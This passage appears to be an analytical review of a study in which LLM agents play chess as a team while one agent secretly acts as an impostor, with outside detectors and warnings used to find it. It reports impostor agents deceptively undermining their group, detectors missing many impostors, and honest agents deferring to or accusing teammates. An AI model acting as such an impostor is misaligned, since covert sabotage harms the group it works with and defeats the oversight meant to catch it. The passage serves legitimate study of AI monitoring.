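Le Mercier and colleagues advise against asking a group to find its own impostors, mainly because warning a group about impostors when it had none lowered its score by about 150 centipawns, as honest agents began to accuse each other and sometimes themselves. The warning also made them produce 57% more reasoning text. The same Gemini model was also poor at finding impostors, missing 61% of them when it judged complete discussions from outside. In addition, the impostor can see any suspicions that the agents discuss openly.

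In the same table, the warning improved the score by 188 centipawns against the weaker impostor and by 429.5 against the stronger one. If we treat these medians as average results, the warning is worthwhile when more than about 45% of games contain the weaker impostor, or more than about 26% contain the stronger one. The advice against the warning makes sense for groups in which impostors are rare, as they probably are in most, but it would be wrong for a group that had good reason to expect one.

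The significance test also does not establish that warned agents played worse chess. The researchers report that warned agents differed from unwarned ones with p < 0.001, but the test combines four measures, including how much the agents wrote before voting. The amount they wrote rose by more than three quarters, while the share of best moves fell only from 69.1% to 66.9%, so the extra writing could account for much of the significance.

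Silent removal succeeded partly because the same agent was the impostor for the whole game in that condition, whereas in the others a randomly chosen agent took the part on each turn. The detector recognised the impostor in only about a third of its turns, but one detection was enough to remove a permanent impostor. It removed the impostor in 89% of games and an honest agent only once. The agents could not build up trust or suspicion over a game because they could not see earlier moves or discussions. Memory of earlier meetings is central to hidden-role games, so a fairer comparison would give the chess agents a permanent impostor and a record of what each teammate had recommended. Le Mercier and colleagues used only one model for the agents, and they caution against applying their conclusions directly to other tasks.

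The most useful result for research on trust scores comes from the games with no impostor in which the outside detector shared its scores. The detector nearly always correctly gave every agent a 0% probability of being an impostor, yet the group's median score fell from +198 to +93. The agents interpreted the report simply as reassurance in only 28% of cases, and as proof that their teammates were competent in another 29%. Agents that had recommended the best move against the majority gave in 85% of the time with the report and 31% without it.

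In a hidden-role game, an agent that knows a player is a crewmate knows not to vote against them. In the chess group, an honest teammate could still be wrong, and the agents confused honesty with being right. Reassured agents deferred to honest teammates who had chosen a bad move, and warned agents accused the weakest honest player of being the impostor.
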